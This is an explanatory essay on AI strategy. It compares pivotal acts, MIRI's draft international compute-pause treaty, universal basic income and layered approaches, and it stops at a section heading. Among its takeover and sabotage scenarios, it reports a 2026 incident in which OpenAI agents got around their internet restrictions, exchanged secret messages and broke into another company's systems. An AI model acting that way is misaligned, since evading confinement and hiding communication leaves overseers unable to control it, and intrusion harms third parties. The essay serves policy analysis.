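# Single decisive fixes in AI strategy: why they appeal, how they fail, and how layered approaches compare

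## What counts as a single decisive fix

A single decisive fix, or one-shot solution, is one decision or event that its backers expect to settle a whole problem. It has to work the first time and is hard to undo. People who plan for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have proposed several, and three come up often.

A *pivotal act* is one large action, usually by a small group using powerful AI, that ends the danger of anyone building unsafe AI. The standard example is "burn all GPUs", meaning destroy the chips that AI runs on, from Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *AGI Ruin* (2022). Yudkowsky uses it to show how powerful the act would have to be and does not recommend it.

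A *global compute pause* is an international agreement that stops AI from advancing by capping or banning large training runs, the computations that produce new AI models. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted one for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead the coalition.

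*Universal basic income* (UBI) is a regular cash payment to everyone, with no means test and no work requirement. In debates about AI, its advocates offer it as the answer for people who lose their jobs to AI.

These proposals address different dangers. Pivotal acts and compute pauses are mainly about AI that nobody can control, while a basic income is about lost wages. The proposals share a form, though to different degrees.

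### Basic AI terms

Today's leading AI models learn their behaviour from data; programmers do not write it line by line. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with contributions from over 100 experts, describes several stages of training. In pre-training, a model processes enormous amounts of data while an automated procedure adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output. In post-training, developers refine the model's abilities and behaviour. A *training run* is one such computation. Using the finished model, for example to answer a question, is a separate activity called *inference*.

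A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models of its day. Some definitions allow for the frontier to move. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), for example, defines frontier AI by its capabilities and sets no fixed threshold for size or training compute. Proposals for a pause use compute because treaty inspectors need something they can measure.

*Compute* is the computing power used to train or run AI. Developers measure training compute in *FLOP* (floating point operations), the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, regardless of how fast the machines are. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or four million billion billion operations. Their draft would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter of that amount.

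FLOP are an imperfect measure of what a model can do, because developers keep finding ways to get more out of each operation. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) separate three trends. A dollar buys about 1.5 times as much compute each year, spending on hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance to about a third each year. Multiplying the three (1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25) gives the yearly growth in *effective compute*, which they round down to 10. A cap in FLOP restrains the growth that comes from hardware but not the growth that comes from algorithms, so Scher and colleagues would also restrict some AI research.

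*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, though Bengio and colleagues note that the word can also refer to the values of particular communities or of society as a whole. Yudkowsky sets a much lower bar for alignment in *AGI Ruin*. He would accept a powerful AI that completes a pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and he claims that even this minimum is too hard to reach with present methods.

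*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all mental tasks. *Superintelligence* is AI that outperforms the best humans at practically every mental task, though authors set different thresholds for it. Scher and colleagues mean AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, whereas Genewein and colleagues mean a system more capable than large organisations of people. The second threshold is probably further from human-level AI, which would leave more opportunity to respond before AI reaches it.

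*Recursive self-improvement* is AI doing the research that produces the next, more capable AI. Partial versions already exist. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 its Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, while people still set the direction of research. In the full version, Claude or a similar system would design and develop its own successor. Genewein and colleagues explain that such a loop could in principle make the rate of growth keep rising, although in finite systems bottlenecks usually slow growth well before it runs away. The time available for people to notice and correct a mistake depends a good deal on when those bottlenecks appear.

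### The four-part test

A proposal is a single decisive fix to the extent that it has four features:

1. It rests on one decision or event.
2. Its advocates claim that it settles the whole problem.
3. It must work the first time.
4. It is hard to undo.

Whether a measure settles "the whole problem" depends on which problem its advocates set out to solve. A successful pivotal act would stop other groups from building dangerous AI. It would not help a translator who has lost work to a chatbot, but nobody proposes it for that purpose.

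Needing to work the first time is different from being hard to undo. A parachute has to open on the first jump, but it isn't permanent. Engineers can repair and adjust a large dam for decades, even though the dam itself is close to permanent.

Yudkowsky gives two reasons in *AGI Ruin* why a plan might allow only one attempt. First, an AI powerful enough to carry out a pivotal act is powerful enough to kill everyone if it is badly aligned, so nobody would be left to learn from the error. Second, a failed attempt that kills nobody still reveals the plan, because people will notice someone trying to burn all the GPUs. The first reason applies to anyone who builds an AI that powerful, whatever its purpose, because they have to run it for a first time. If Yudkowsky is right about this, the need to succeed on the first attempt comes from the technology, and a plan made of many cautious measures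 would face it too.

The *layered approach*, by contrast, uses many partial measures together. Nobody expects any one of them to settle the problem, each covers some of the others' failures, and each stays open to correction. Safety specialists call part of this *defence-in-depth*, which Bengio and colleagues define as several layers of independent safeguards, so that if one fails, others still prevent harm. The layered approach adds regular revision, as does incrementalism, the practice of making small policy changes, watching the results and adjusting.

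Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* is an example from the debate about jobs. It recommends better labour statistics and faster benefit systems whatever happens, with further measures depending on how high unemployment rises. At roughly 5%, these include training grants and wage insurance, which compensates people who have to take a lower-paying job. At 10%, the priority becomes expanded unemployment insurance, with relief for basic needs. If one programme works poorly, the others continue, and policymakers can change course in response to new statistics.

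A layered approach can be ambitious. A government could reject small steps and still want a dozen large measures at once. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), for example, warns that "incremental policy updates won't be enough" and then offers a slate of ideas.

### Where the three proposals fall

Most real proposals have only some of the four features, or have them only in part. The three proposals differ in how fully they have them.

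| Feature | Pivotal act | Global compute pause | Universal basic income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rests on one decision or event | Yes | Partly: one treaty with many controls | Partly: one law, repeated payments |
| Claims to settle the whole problem | Yes, for rival AI projects | No, in the 2025 draft | For income only |
| Must work the first time | Yes | Partly: some breaches are survivable | No |
| Hard to undo | Yes, for everyone outside the group | Less so: members can change or lift the limits | Depends on what it replaces |

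The pivotal act is at one end of the range. Yudkowsky argues that a much weaker act would not be enough, because other developers could still build a dangerous system some months later. The act has to be permanent for the people it targets, because it would not stop them if they could simply reverse it. In some versions, only the group that carried out the act could later reverse it.

The compute pause is harder to classify, because the proposal is closer to the layered approach than the word "pause" suggests. Scher and colleagues propose that governments start with transparency and confidence-building measures and work up to the full agreement, which combines limits on training with chip tracking, inspections and restrictions on research. Members could change the FLOP limits after the agreement took effect, and could lift the restrictions altogether once certain conditions held, including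 a years-long record of success in alignment research.

The draft is mixed, though, on whether the agreement has to work the first time. If members caught a country cheating, they could respond with diplomacy and sanctions and then escalate. But an undetected project could end in superintelligence, and then there would be nothing left to enforce. Scher and colleagues also want the halt to begin before anyone trains a dangerous system, because afterwards governments would have to control inference as well as training, which would take more invasive measures.

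The usual definition of basic income comes from the Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), an educational charity. Its *About basic income* lists five characteristics: the payment is periodic, in cash, individual, universal and unconditional. The definition leaves open the amount, the source of the money and any cuts to other benefits. A legislature could therefore start with a small payment, watch what happens and change the amount the following year, so a basic income does not have to work the first time. How hard it would be to undo depends mostly on the cuts to other benefits. A government that added a small payment to its existing benefits could withdraw it, but one that had closed its unemployment and housing programmes to pay for a larger sum would have to rebuild them first.

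### Strong claims and modest claims

Advocates of the same measure can make different claims about it. The *strong claim* is that the measure would solve the problem on its own. The *modest claim* is that the measure is necessary, or that it allows more time for other work.

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement to hold off superintelligence, which would not by itself make superintelligence safe. They write that "the only acceptable solution" is to prevent its creation until people have dealt with the catastrophic risks, and a reader who misses that condition will take away a stronger claim than they make. In late 2025, they believed the agreement would be technically sufficient to hold off superintelligence if governments adopted it then. They leave the safety problem to alignment research during the halt, and they expect world leaders to need years for other problems too, such as mass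 unemployment and the concentration of power. They also allow that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially and still not be enough, and that the agreement might fail.

Anthropic asks for less in *When AI builds itself*, arguing that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development so that society and alignment research can keep up. The company adds that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

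On jobs, Anthropic calls financial support necessary but "not sufficient", partly because there is dignity in work. Its framework includes basic income only for unprecedented levels of unemployment, as one possibility alongside public wealth funds and schemes that give people a share in companies. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, likewise reserves universal basic income for the case in which AI permanently lowers the demand for labour. Amodei thinks policy can buy time, but that it is up to society as a whole to work out meaning and purpose. Committed basic-income campaigners may well claim more for the policy than either text does.

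Pivotal acts come closest to the strong claim, since they are meant to end the danger outright. But some writers on alignment also use the term for events that drastically raise the chance of a good outcome without securing it. One of their examples is an AI that copies fifty human researchers into software and runs them 10,000 times faster than normal. Alignment would still be unsolved, but the researchers would have far more time to work on it.

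The difference affects how a critic should argue. Showing that a basic income cannot give people a purpose refutes hardly anyone, since Amodei agrees that it can't. To refute the modest claim, a critic has to show that other measures would work as well, that people would waste the extra time, or that gaining it would make matters worse. Anthropic itself raises the last possibility, saying that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it simply lets the least cautious developers catch up.

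## Pivotal acts: one intervention to end the race

Yudkowsky introduced the term *pivotal act*. An early definition on Arbital, an online reference site, covered any action that would make a large positive difference a billion years later. In debates about strategy, people mostly use the term more narrowly, to mean that a developer with a safe AI shuts down everyone else's projects. Most of the criticism is of this narrower version.

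### The plan, step by step

1. A developer builds an AI that is just capable enough for one very large task, and aligned enough to do it without killing everyone.
2. The developer uses the AI to stop every other group from building an unsafe one.
3. The developer keeps them stopped.
4. People use the time gained to solve the rest of the alignment problem.

The plan appeals to people who think alignment is hard, because an AI built for one task should be easier to align than one that has to look after the world indefinitely. Yudkowsky still expects the task to be dangerous. In *AGI Ruin* he compares an AI performing a pivotal act to a nuclear core, which melts down unless its operators actively maintain the design properties that keep it stable.

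Stopping the other groups once would not be enough, since factories can replace destroyed chips. One suggestion, from a discussion on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers, was to run thousands of very fast software copies of the best human thinkers. The copies would monitor AI projects worldwide and intervene locally before anything dangerous happened, without mass destruction of property.

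Participants in a related discussion complained that others were calling anything that delayed AGI by a few years a pivotal act. They said a delay qualifies only if somebody has a plan that will work in that time, or if the group behind it can extend the delay for as long as the work takes.

### Yudkowsky's premises

The case for a pivotal act starts from the claim that one careless developer is enough to cause disaster. Yudkowsky expects that two years after the leading developer gains the ability to destroy the world, five others will have it too, followed by weaker and weaker groups. A careful leader therefore cannot prevent disaster just by building something safe. He writes that a sponge is safe, but building one does not stop Facebook AI Research, his usual example of a laboratory that dismissed safety, from destroying the world six months later.

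He also argues that voluntary restraint by every powerful developer would only postpone the deadline, because chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. The one exception he allows is a complete worldwide halt to progress in both hardware and software. In 2022 he saw little sign of cooperation on that scale, since the leaders of some large laboratories openly disdained talk of AGI safety.

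His remaining premise is that weak measures do not change the outcome. Preventing anyone else from building AGI takes a great deal of power, so an AI that could do it cannot be kept safe by keeping it weak. "There are no pivotal weak acts," he writes. Using a language model to improve public debate might be worthwhile, but it would not stop a rival laboratory from building AGI.

He says his placeholder, "burn all GPUs", mildly overestimates the power required. He would not choose it in practice, because tiny machines hunting for chips all over the world would be needlessly difficult to align. He expected every real candidate to stay outside the Overton window, the range of ideas people can respectably discuss, so he picked an example he could truthfully say he did not advocate. He also uses it to test alignment proposals, and says many fail when someone asks how they would align a system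 able to shut down all the world's GPUs.

The argument for a pivotal act depends mostly on the claim that weak measures would fail. If governments could enforce limits on AI with the tools they already have, nobody would need to run an AI powerful enough to burn the world's chips.

### Critch's objection

In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, Andrew Critch (2022) accepts much of this, including that AGI could cause human extinction and that, if the world lets other projects continue, one of them will probably do so eventually. But he denies that the first group to build a safe AGI should therefore use it to destroy everyone else's hardware. Well before then, he argues, a company will probably have other surprising capabilities that it can demonstrate to neutral and influential outsiders, who can then help bring in regulation.

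Much of the harm he describes would come before anyone carried out the act. A laboratory planning to shut down its competitors by force has to hire people who can tolerate an adversarial stance towards the rest of the world. Those people will find it hard to work in good faith with other institutions. As the staff grows, they will also distrust each other, because a new colleague with different opinions might turn against the plan. If they do obtain a powerful technology, they will feel pressure to use it before competitors can defend themselves.

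Competitors will hear about the plan, for instance from staff who leave, and will have reason to fear for their control over the future, and even for their physical safety if an attack on their hardware goes wrong. So Critch expects them to race harder and take more risks. Governments also have reason for alarm, since the plan involves breaking property law and crossing state borders.

Critch thinks humanity should develop shutdown technology for emergencies, such as non-nuclear devices that disable hardware with an electromagnetic pulse. But he objects to AGI developers planning to build it themselves.

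Two months later, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), he described an alternative. A *pivotal outcome* is a change large enough to put humanity on a safer path, and a *pivotal process* is a way of reaching it in which many institutions each do part of the work. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes far more secure and a network of pulse emitters shuts down any infrastructure that appears to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on everyone, but a pivotal process if several states and companies separately designed, built and installed the parts.

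He thinks the process would be safer because it would not change the whole world at once, and easier because it would not make others fear a unilateral takeover. He quotes Yudkowsky's passage on weak acts with approval but draws the opposite lesson, that if any single actor would need something unsafe to do the job alone, no single actor should try. He admits that the coordination problems are very hard and does not predict that humanity will solve them.

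### Replies in the comment threads

Replying to *Pivotal Act Intentions* on the discussion forum LessWrong, the researcher John Wentworth asked how a demonstration of AI capabilities would lead governments to jointly prevent dangerous AI when the world had not banned gain-of-function research, which gives pathogens new abilities, such as spreading more easily. Yudkowsky called it "obviously impossible in real life" for humanity to develop the emergency shutdown capability Critch wanted. He challenged Critch to get gain-of-function research banned first, as a much simpler task.

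Participants in a later discussion thought the comparison was weak. One pointed out that the United States had already begun a costly and disruptive policy of denying AI-training chips to China, and knew of nothing on that scale against gain-of-function research. The chip policy is good evidence that governments take AI seriously, but much weaker evidence that they would agree on a worldwide ban, since export controls are also a way to win a race.

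Scott Alexander, who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, took a middle position. He agreed that founding a company to commit a pivotal act is not necessarily a good idea. But he suggested that a developer who finds it could build an AI capable of destroying all competing projects has evidence that time is short, and perhaps should act in that unusual situation. This position only partly answers Critch's worry about fear and racing, because competitors cannot easily tell a laboratory that would act only in an emergency from one that already plans to act.

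Critch argued that a pivotal act requires years of preparation, and that people who judge the act alone overlook some of its downsides. A participant in the thread accepted that the intention might cause problems, but said the strategically relevant question was whether aiming for a unilateral act was still the better choice. The answer depends on how likely the regulatory route is to work, as well as on the downsides Critch listed.

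Another participant, who had experience building hardware and software systems, doubted that the act was feasible. The commenter compared it to Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges. Its makers, probably two states, knew exactly which equipment they were attacking, and by this commenter's estimate they destroyed perhaps 10% of it. A pivotal act would have to reach every competitor, including those with machines cut off from the internet and spare chips in storage. Building new kinds of machines for the job would require factories, suppliers and repeated testing, during which employees would talk and competitors would notice. A much more intelligent AI might shorten the work, but the commenter argued that it would still have to start from existing factories.

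In a comment on Critch's second post, Yudkowsky asked about the "world global dictatorship" that would run the pulse emitters, and what would happen to countries that refused to have their computers monitored. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about these things being scary, and that vague proposals only sound gentler. His criticism of the example is fair. Spreading the work among many institutions changes who holds the power, but somebody still has to monitor the world's computers and force some of them to stop. Critch had deliberately set aside whether the immune system would be enough, so the post barely covers enforcement.

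Another reply distinguished two meanings of "safer". A project that waits for other institutions is less likely to cause a catastrophe itself, but a catastrophe may be more likely overall if waiting lets a less careful project overtake it.

### The DeepMind team's view in 2022

In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022), eight members of the team, speaking for themselves, rated Yudkowsky's points. His claim that a pivotal act is necessary was among the four they disagreed with most. They thought the period of acute danger had to end somehow, but they didn't think a small number of actors had to end it through one discrete, unilateral action.

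One anonymous commenter mostly agreed with Yudkowsky but thought that an understandable strategy on a human timescale would probably be enough. Another thought that humans could end the danger without using an AGI. The longest comment questioned the idea that a tiny group is responsible for saving the world. This commenter thought that a tiny group would want to build a tremendously ambitious AGI, while the vast majority of people would support not building it. Better uses for an AGI, in their view, would therefore include explaining the risks and devising better regulation.

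A team member later explained in the comments that the disagreement was mainly about facts. Most of the team thought it unlikely that a small group would need to take a gameboard-flipping action, and they also disliked the framing for reasons like Critch's.

The team was more divided over Yudkowsky's claim that no weak pivotal act exists. Some members agreed if "pivotal act" meant one discrete, powerful action, or if the aim was to prevent any other AGI from ever existing. Another member disagreed because there might be engineering solutions that don't need a powerful general-purpose AI. The team traced much of the dispute to whether global cooperation is so difficult that an AGI would have to deploy powerful new technology to make it work. People who believe it is will see a pivotal act as much harder to avoid.

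The survey is a useful record of where informed people disagreed, but its sample was only eight people, and they worked for a laboratory that a competitor's pivotal act would have shut down.

### Whether the act would buy enough time

Even a successful pivotal act may gain less time than its supporters hope. One forum discussion considered a crude version, a nuclear strike on every chip factory on Earth, which might delay AI by ten years. One participant doubted that the world would be in a better position afterward. Another replied that ten years would certainly be pivotal for someone who expected AI to kill everyone in six months to two years, because people would have 5 to 20 times as long to work on alignment. The extra time would not guarantee that they solved the problem.

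Another objection concerns *internal time pressure*, which remains after outside competitors are gone. A contributor to LessWrong imagined an AI that shuts down all unauthorised projects completely and permanently, with permission from the United Nations Security Council. A global electorate then has to choose the goal of a much more powerful successor. The electorate might still have to hurry, for example because people want the benefits of the new system or because the coalition behind the shutdown is falling apart. In this scenario, only one of the many proposed goals has a serious flaw, but if the electorate chooses it before anybody notices, humanity dies out contentedly over a few dozen generations.

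The scenario is contrived and deliberately favorable to the pivotal act. It shows that ending the race between projects removes only one source of haste. The group would also need a way to resist its own supporters' demands to move on, which could become harder the more people it answers to.

### A country that wins the race

A government could also take the laboratory's place. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) calls this scenario the US National Project, in which the United States races to develop advanced AI and then uses its lead to establish unilateral control over AI development worldwide. Barnett and Scher base the scenario on stories by Amodei and by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher.

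A state has some advantages over a company. It can combine several AI projects, protect them with stronger security and keep dangerous models away from terrorists. It also has an army, so it may not need such powerful technology to make others comply.

The United States would still have to stay ahead without provoking a war, avoid building a misaligned system while hurrying, and prevent its own officials from using the project to seize power. It would then have to turn better AI into a decisive advantage over other countries. Barnett and Scher also ask how the project would recognise that its own strategy had become too dangerous, a question that applies to any pivotal act. A government that has justified the race as a matter of survival will also find it hard to stop.

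Barnett and Scher compare this scenario with three others. "Harmful lock-in" in the table means the world gets stuck with bad values or conditions, such as a stable global dictatorship.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Mutual threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Light regulation of private companies | High | High | Medium | Medium |
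| Off switch, then a halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

The paper's ratings are subjective, and they favour the halt. Someone who thinks alignment is fairly easy would rate the national project's risk of losing control lower, though the risks of war and dictatorship would remain.

### Sabotage by rivals

Other countries may try to stop the leading project before it can carry out a pivotal act. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that any state making an aggressive bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side dares to attack because the other would strike back.

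They argue that rivals have a reason to interfere whether or not the leading state can keep control of its AI. Losing control would endanger every country, while keeping it may give the leading state what they call a *strategic monopoly*, an advantage big enough to overturn the nuclear balance. For example, an AI that could find every hidden submarine and mobile missile launcher would threaten the weapons that other states rely on for retaliation. Rivals could secretly degrade a training run, attack a data centre through its computers or, in the extreme, bomb it.

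Hendrycks and colleagues say that the leading AI powers are already in something like this position. To keep it stable, they recommend that states build data centres far from cities, let rivals see enough of what happens inside them, and explain in advance how they would escalate. Without such measures, a government could mistake an ordinary project for a bid for dominance, or respond to a minor attack with a major one.

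The commenter's doubts about Stuxnet matter less here, because a saboteur only has to delay one large project whose location it probably knows, while a group attempting a pivotal act has to stop every such project for good. An announced or easily detected attempt therefore looks unpromising.

Barnett and Scher point out that deterrence by sabotage works only if rivals can both see and damage a project, so it would not stop a hidden bid. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, which makes a project hard to conceal, but that could change. Security also has to be strong enough to keep the models from terrorists but weak enough for foreign governments to watch and disrupt the work. Barnett and Scher leave open how stable this arrangement would be, and they rate its risk of war as high.

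### From pivotal acts to treaties

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, began to move from alignment research to policy and communications in mid-2023 and announced the change in early 2024. Its governance researchers Barnett and Scher now recommend an international "off switch", followed at some point by a halt. The off switch would be the technical, legal and institutional capacity to halt dangerous AI work on demand. They consider a race for unilateral control unacceptably dangerous.

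The plan has changed more than the premises. Barnett and Scher still expect superintelligence built soon to escape human control by default, and think that light regulation leaves the world in great danger. Their halt resembles the exception Yudkowsky allowed in *AGI Ruin*, where he wrote that restraint would work only if progress stopped everywhere. Their research agenda still covers the alternative, including how a US project might achieve a decisive advantage and how it could switch to a safer strategy. They also list "not a complete strategy" among the drawbacks of the halt, which might have to last for decades while researchers learn to build AI safely.

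A governance team wrote the agenda, and it is not a personal retraction by Yudkowsky. At least one other former proponent of a pivotal act has been more explicit. This forum contributor had favoured using an aligned AI to create fast software copies of human minds, but later wrote that AI-enabled pivotal acts were no longer the best path forward. The contributor argued that alignment had turned out to be too hard to rely on, so countries should ban dangerous technology by international agreement while researchers look for ways to enhance human abilities. When somebody suggested keeping less consensual options in reserve in case that failed, the contributor asked how anyone would know it had failed, since by the time they were sure it would probably be too late to try anything else.

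## A global compute pause: what the treaty would do and where it could break

A global compute pause, like a pivotal act, aims to stop everyone from building dangerous AI, but governments would enforce it, mostly with inspectors and export controls. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues on MIRI's governance team published a full draft of such a treaty, with fifteen articles and notes on each. The draft includes enough numbers and procedures for a reader to check whether it would work.

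### From an open letter to a draft treaty

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists signed it, including Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. If the laboratories refused, the signatories wanted governments to "step in and institute a moratorium", a line that Senator Bernie Sanders's office quoted in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. The laboratories did not pause, and governments did not impose a moratorium. GPT-4 was the first model to take more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and by 2025 about 30 models had, according to MIRI's *Summary* of its draft.

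Later proposals dropped the six-month period. In late 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a treaty built around a global compute cap, which would ban any AI system whose training exceeded an agreed amount of computation. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised another statement, which called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. The MIRI draft followed a month later.

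### What members would have to do

An *Executive Council*, at first only the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. A *Coalition Technical Body* would coordinate inspections and update the limits, but either country could veto its decisions. In an emergency, the body's director could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

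Developers would have to report any training run above 10²² FLOP in advance and hand over the code and data for review. Both American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve the run in writing. New runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, although the technical body could exempt uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP covers further post-training of models that existed before the agreement. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. Governments cannot recall downloaded copies, but they could try to stop people from making large improvements to them.

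The draft measures hardware in *H100-equivalents*, after a widely used Nvidia chip that performs about 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. Scher and colleagues assume that developers would use a less precise number format, which doubles the chips' peak speed, but would achieve only half of that peak. Sixteen chips would then do about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ useful operations a second and take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP. The table applies the same calculation to larger clusters, which would lose some efficiency in practice.

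| Training compute | Rule in the draft | 16 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Approval and monitoring above this | 7.3 days | 2.8 hours | 1.7 minutes |
| 10²³ FLOP | No post-training of older models above this | 73 days | 28 hours | 17 minutes |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | No new training above this | 2 years | 12 days | 2.8 hours |

Scher and colleagues describe the 10²⁴ FLOP limit as slightly below what developers used for models near the state of the art in August 2025, citing DeepSeek-V3, which took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But DeepSeek-V3 was an economical model, and GPT-4 had already taken more than ten times the limit in 2023. The ban would force the largest American companies to train with far less compute.

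Members would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into a facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to a well-funded university laboratory's cluster, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Factories could keep making AI chips as long as inspectors could track them.

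Members would also restrict research into better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many sites, and faster or more efficient AI chips. The technical body would decide which of this research to monitor and which nobody may do, fund, teach or publish. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, could continue.

A member with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb the project. That member would have to explain its reasons publicly, and the council would review the action. The other members would agree not to retaliate. The draft would regulate the kind of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to attempt anyway.

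### The case for it, and its caveats

Scher and colleagues argue mainly from the size of the risk. They write that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%, and that governments already demand strict precautions against dangers hundreds of times less likely. They do not expect developers to solve alignment before someone builds superintelligence. Since nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce a dangerous system, they want a low compute limit set early. Someone who thinks alignment is fairly easy will see much less reason to accept the treaty's drawbacks.

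Scher and colleagues list many of the treaty's considerable drawbacks. People would lose the benefits of more capable AI, the United States would give up its technological lead, and inspections could expose secrets. Governments could also abuse their new powers to monitor chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous for freedom, because one to ten people might control an aligned superintelligence.

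Proponents of the treaty think inspectors could enforce its limits because so few companies can make the hardware. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors in them. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines needed to produce those processors.

When their paper appeared in the proceedings of IASEAI, an AI safety conference, in July 2026, Scher and colleagues still described the agreement as technically sufficient "if implemented today". But their technical assessment dates from 2025. That August, they judged that just running existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. If it could, inspectors would have to police inference too, which might be impossible.

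Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code. This does not prove that the danger point has passed, but a government adopting the draft treaty now would need to reassess what existing models can do, and would probably need stricter rules on their use.

Scher and colleagues also say that the political will for the agreement does not exist. MIRI answers that political will for a policy is often missing until circumstances suddenly change, for instance after a near miss.

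### Calls for a ban in 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,000 of OpenAI's AI agents got around the restrictions that kept them off the internet. They exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and broke into another company's computers. In *Pause AI Development NOW* (2026), Bernie Sanders, an independent US senator from Vermont, used the incident to argue for an immediate pause on advanced AI and a permanent, worldwide ban on superintelligence. He had already written to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in August, asking them to pause and quoting their own safety pledges (Stanciuc, *Bernie Sanders just told three AI CEOs to stop building*, 2026). According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), he was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

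On 23 September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. The maximum penalty would be 20 years in prison. The same day, Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments to act without waiting for another warning shot.

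The bill defines what it bans by capability, whereas the MIRI draft uses compute. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. A court could read this to cover models already on sale. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit capabilities, but they chose compute because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained.

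The bill would also apply only to the United States at first, while directing the government to seek agreements with other countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. International agreements would therefore need to follow quickly.

Senator Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence faced long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026), although several employees of AI companies endorsed it. Public opinion may be more favourable. Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, cites a Politico poll in which about two out of three Americans saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity,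 though people can believe that without supporting this bill.

Some company leaders have said they would accept a slowdown if others joined. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause on that condition, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down, according to Senator Bernie Sanders's office. AI companies have also proposed slowing down in stages, which differs from a full stop.

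### Better algorithms and smaller training runs

A fixed limit on compute becomes weaker as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given level of ability kept falling by two-thirds each year, then in a little over four years a run of 10²² FLOP could match what takes 10²⁴ FLOP now. A cluster small enough to escape monitoring could finish that run in a week. Eventually ordinary home computers would become dangerous, and Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could or should monitor them.

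Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of normal progress. Inspectors might have little warning of a similar discovery during the pause.

A government could cheat without waiting for better algorithms. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 advanced chips is easy to find, and one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. Yet 1,000 hidden H100s could reach the treaty's training limit in about 12 days and do about thirty times that much training in a year.

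Scher and colleagues have several answers. Investigators could trace chips through sales records, since even secret government projects probably bought theirs through ordinary suppliers. The research restrictions would slow improvements in algorithms, and the ban on studying dispersed training would make it harder to split a large run among small sites. The technical body could also lower the limits, for example by covering clusters of more than 8 H100s.

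Tracing old chips should get easier with time, because they wear out and inspectors would track their replacements. Algorithmic progress, however, is likely to become a bigger problem. Lowering the compute limits is a weak remedy, because smaller clusters are harder to find and, after thirty days, a lower limit would need the approval of both the United States and China. In the long run, the compute limits can work only if the research restrictions also work.

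### Countries that stay outside

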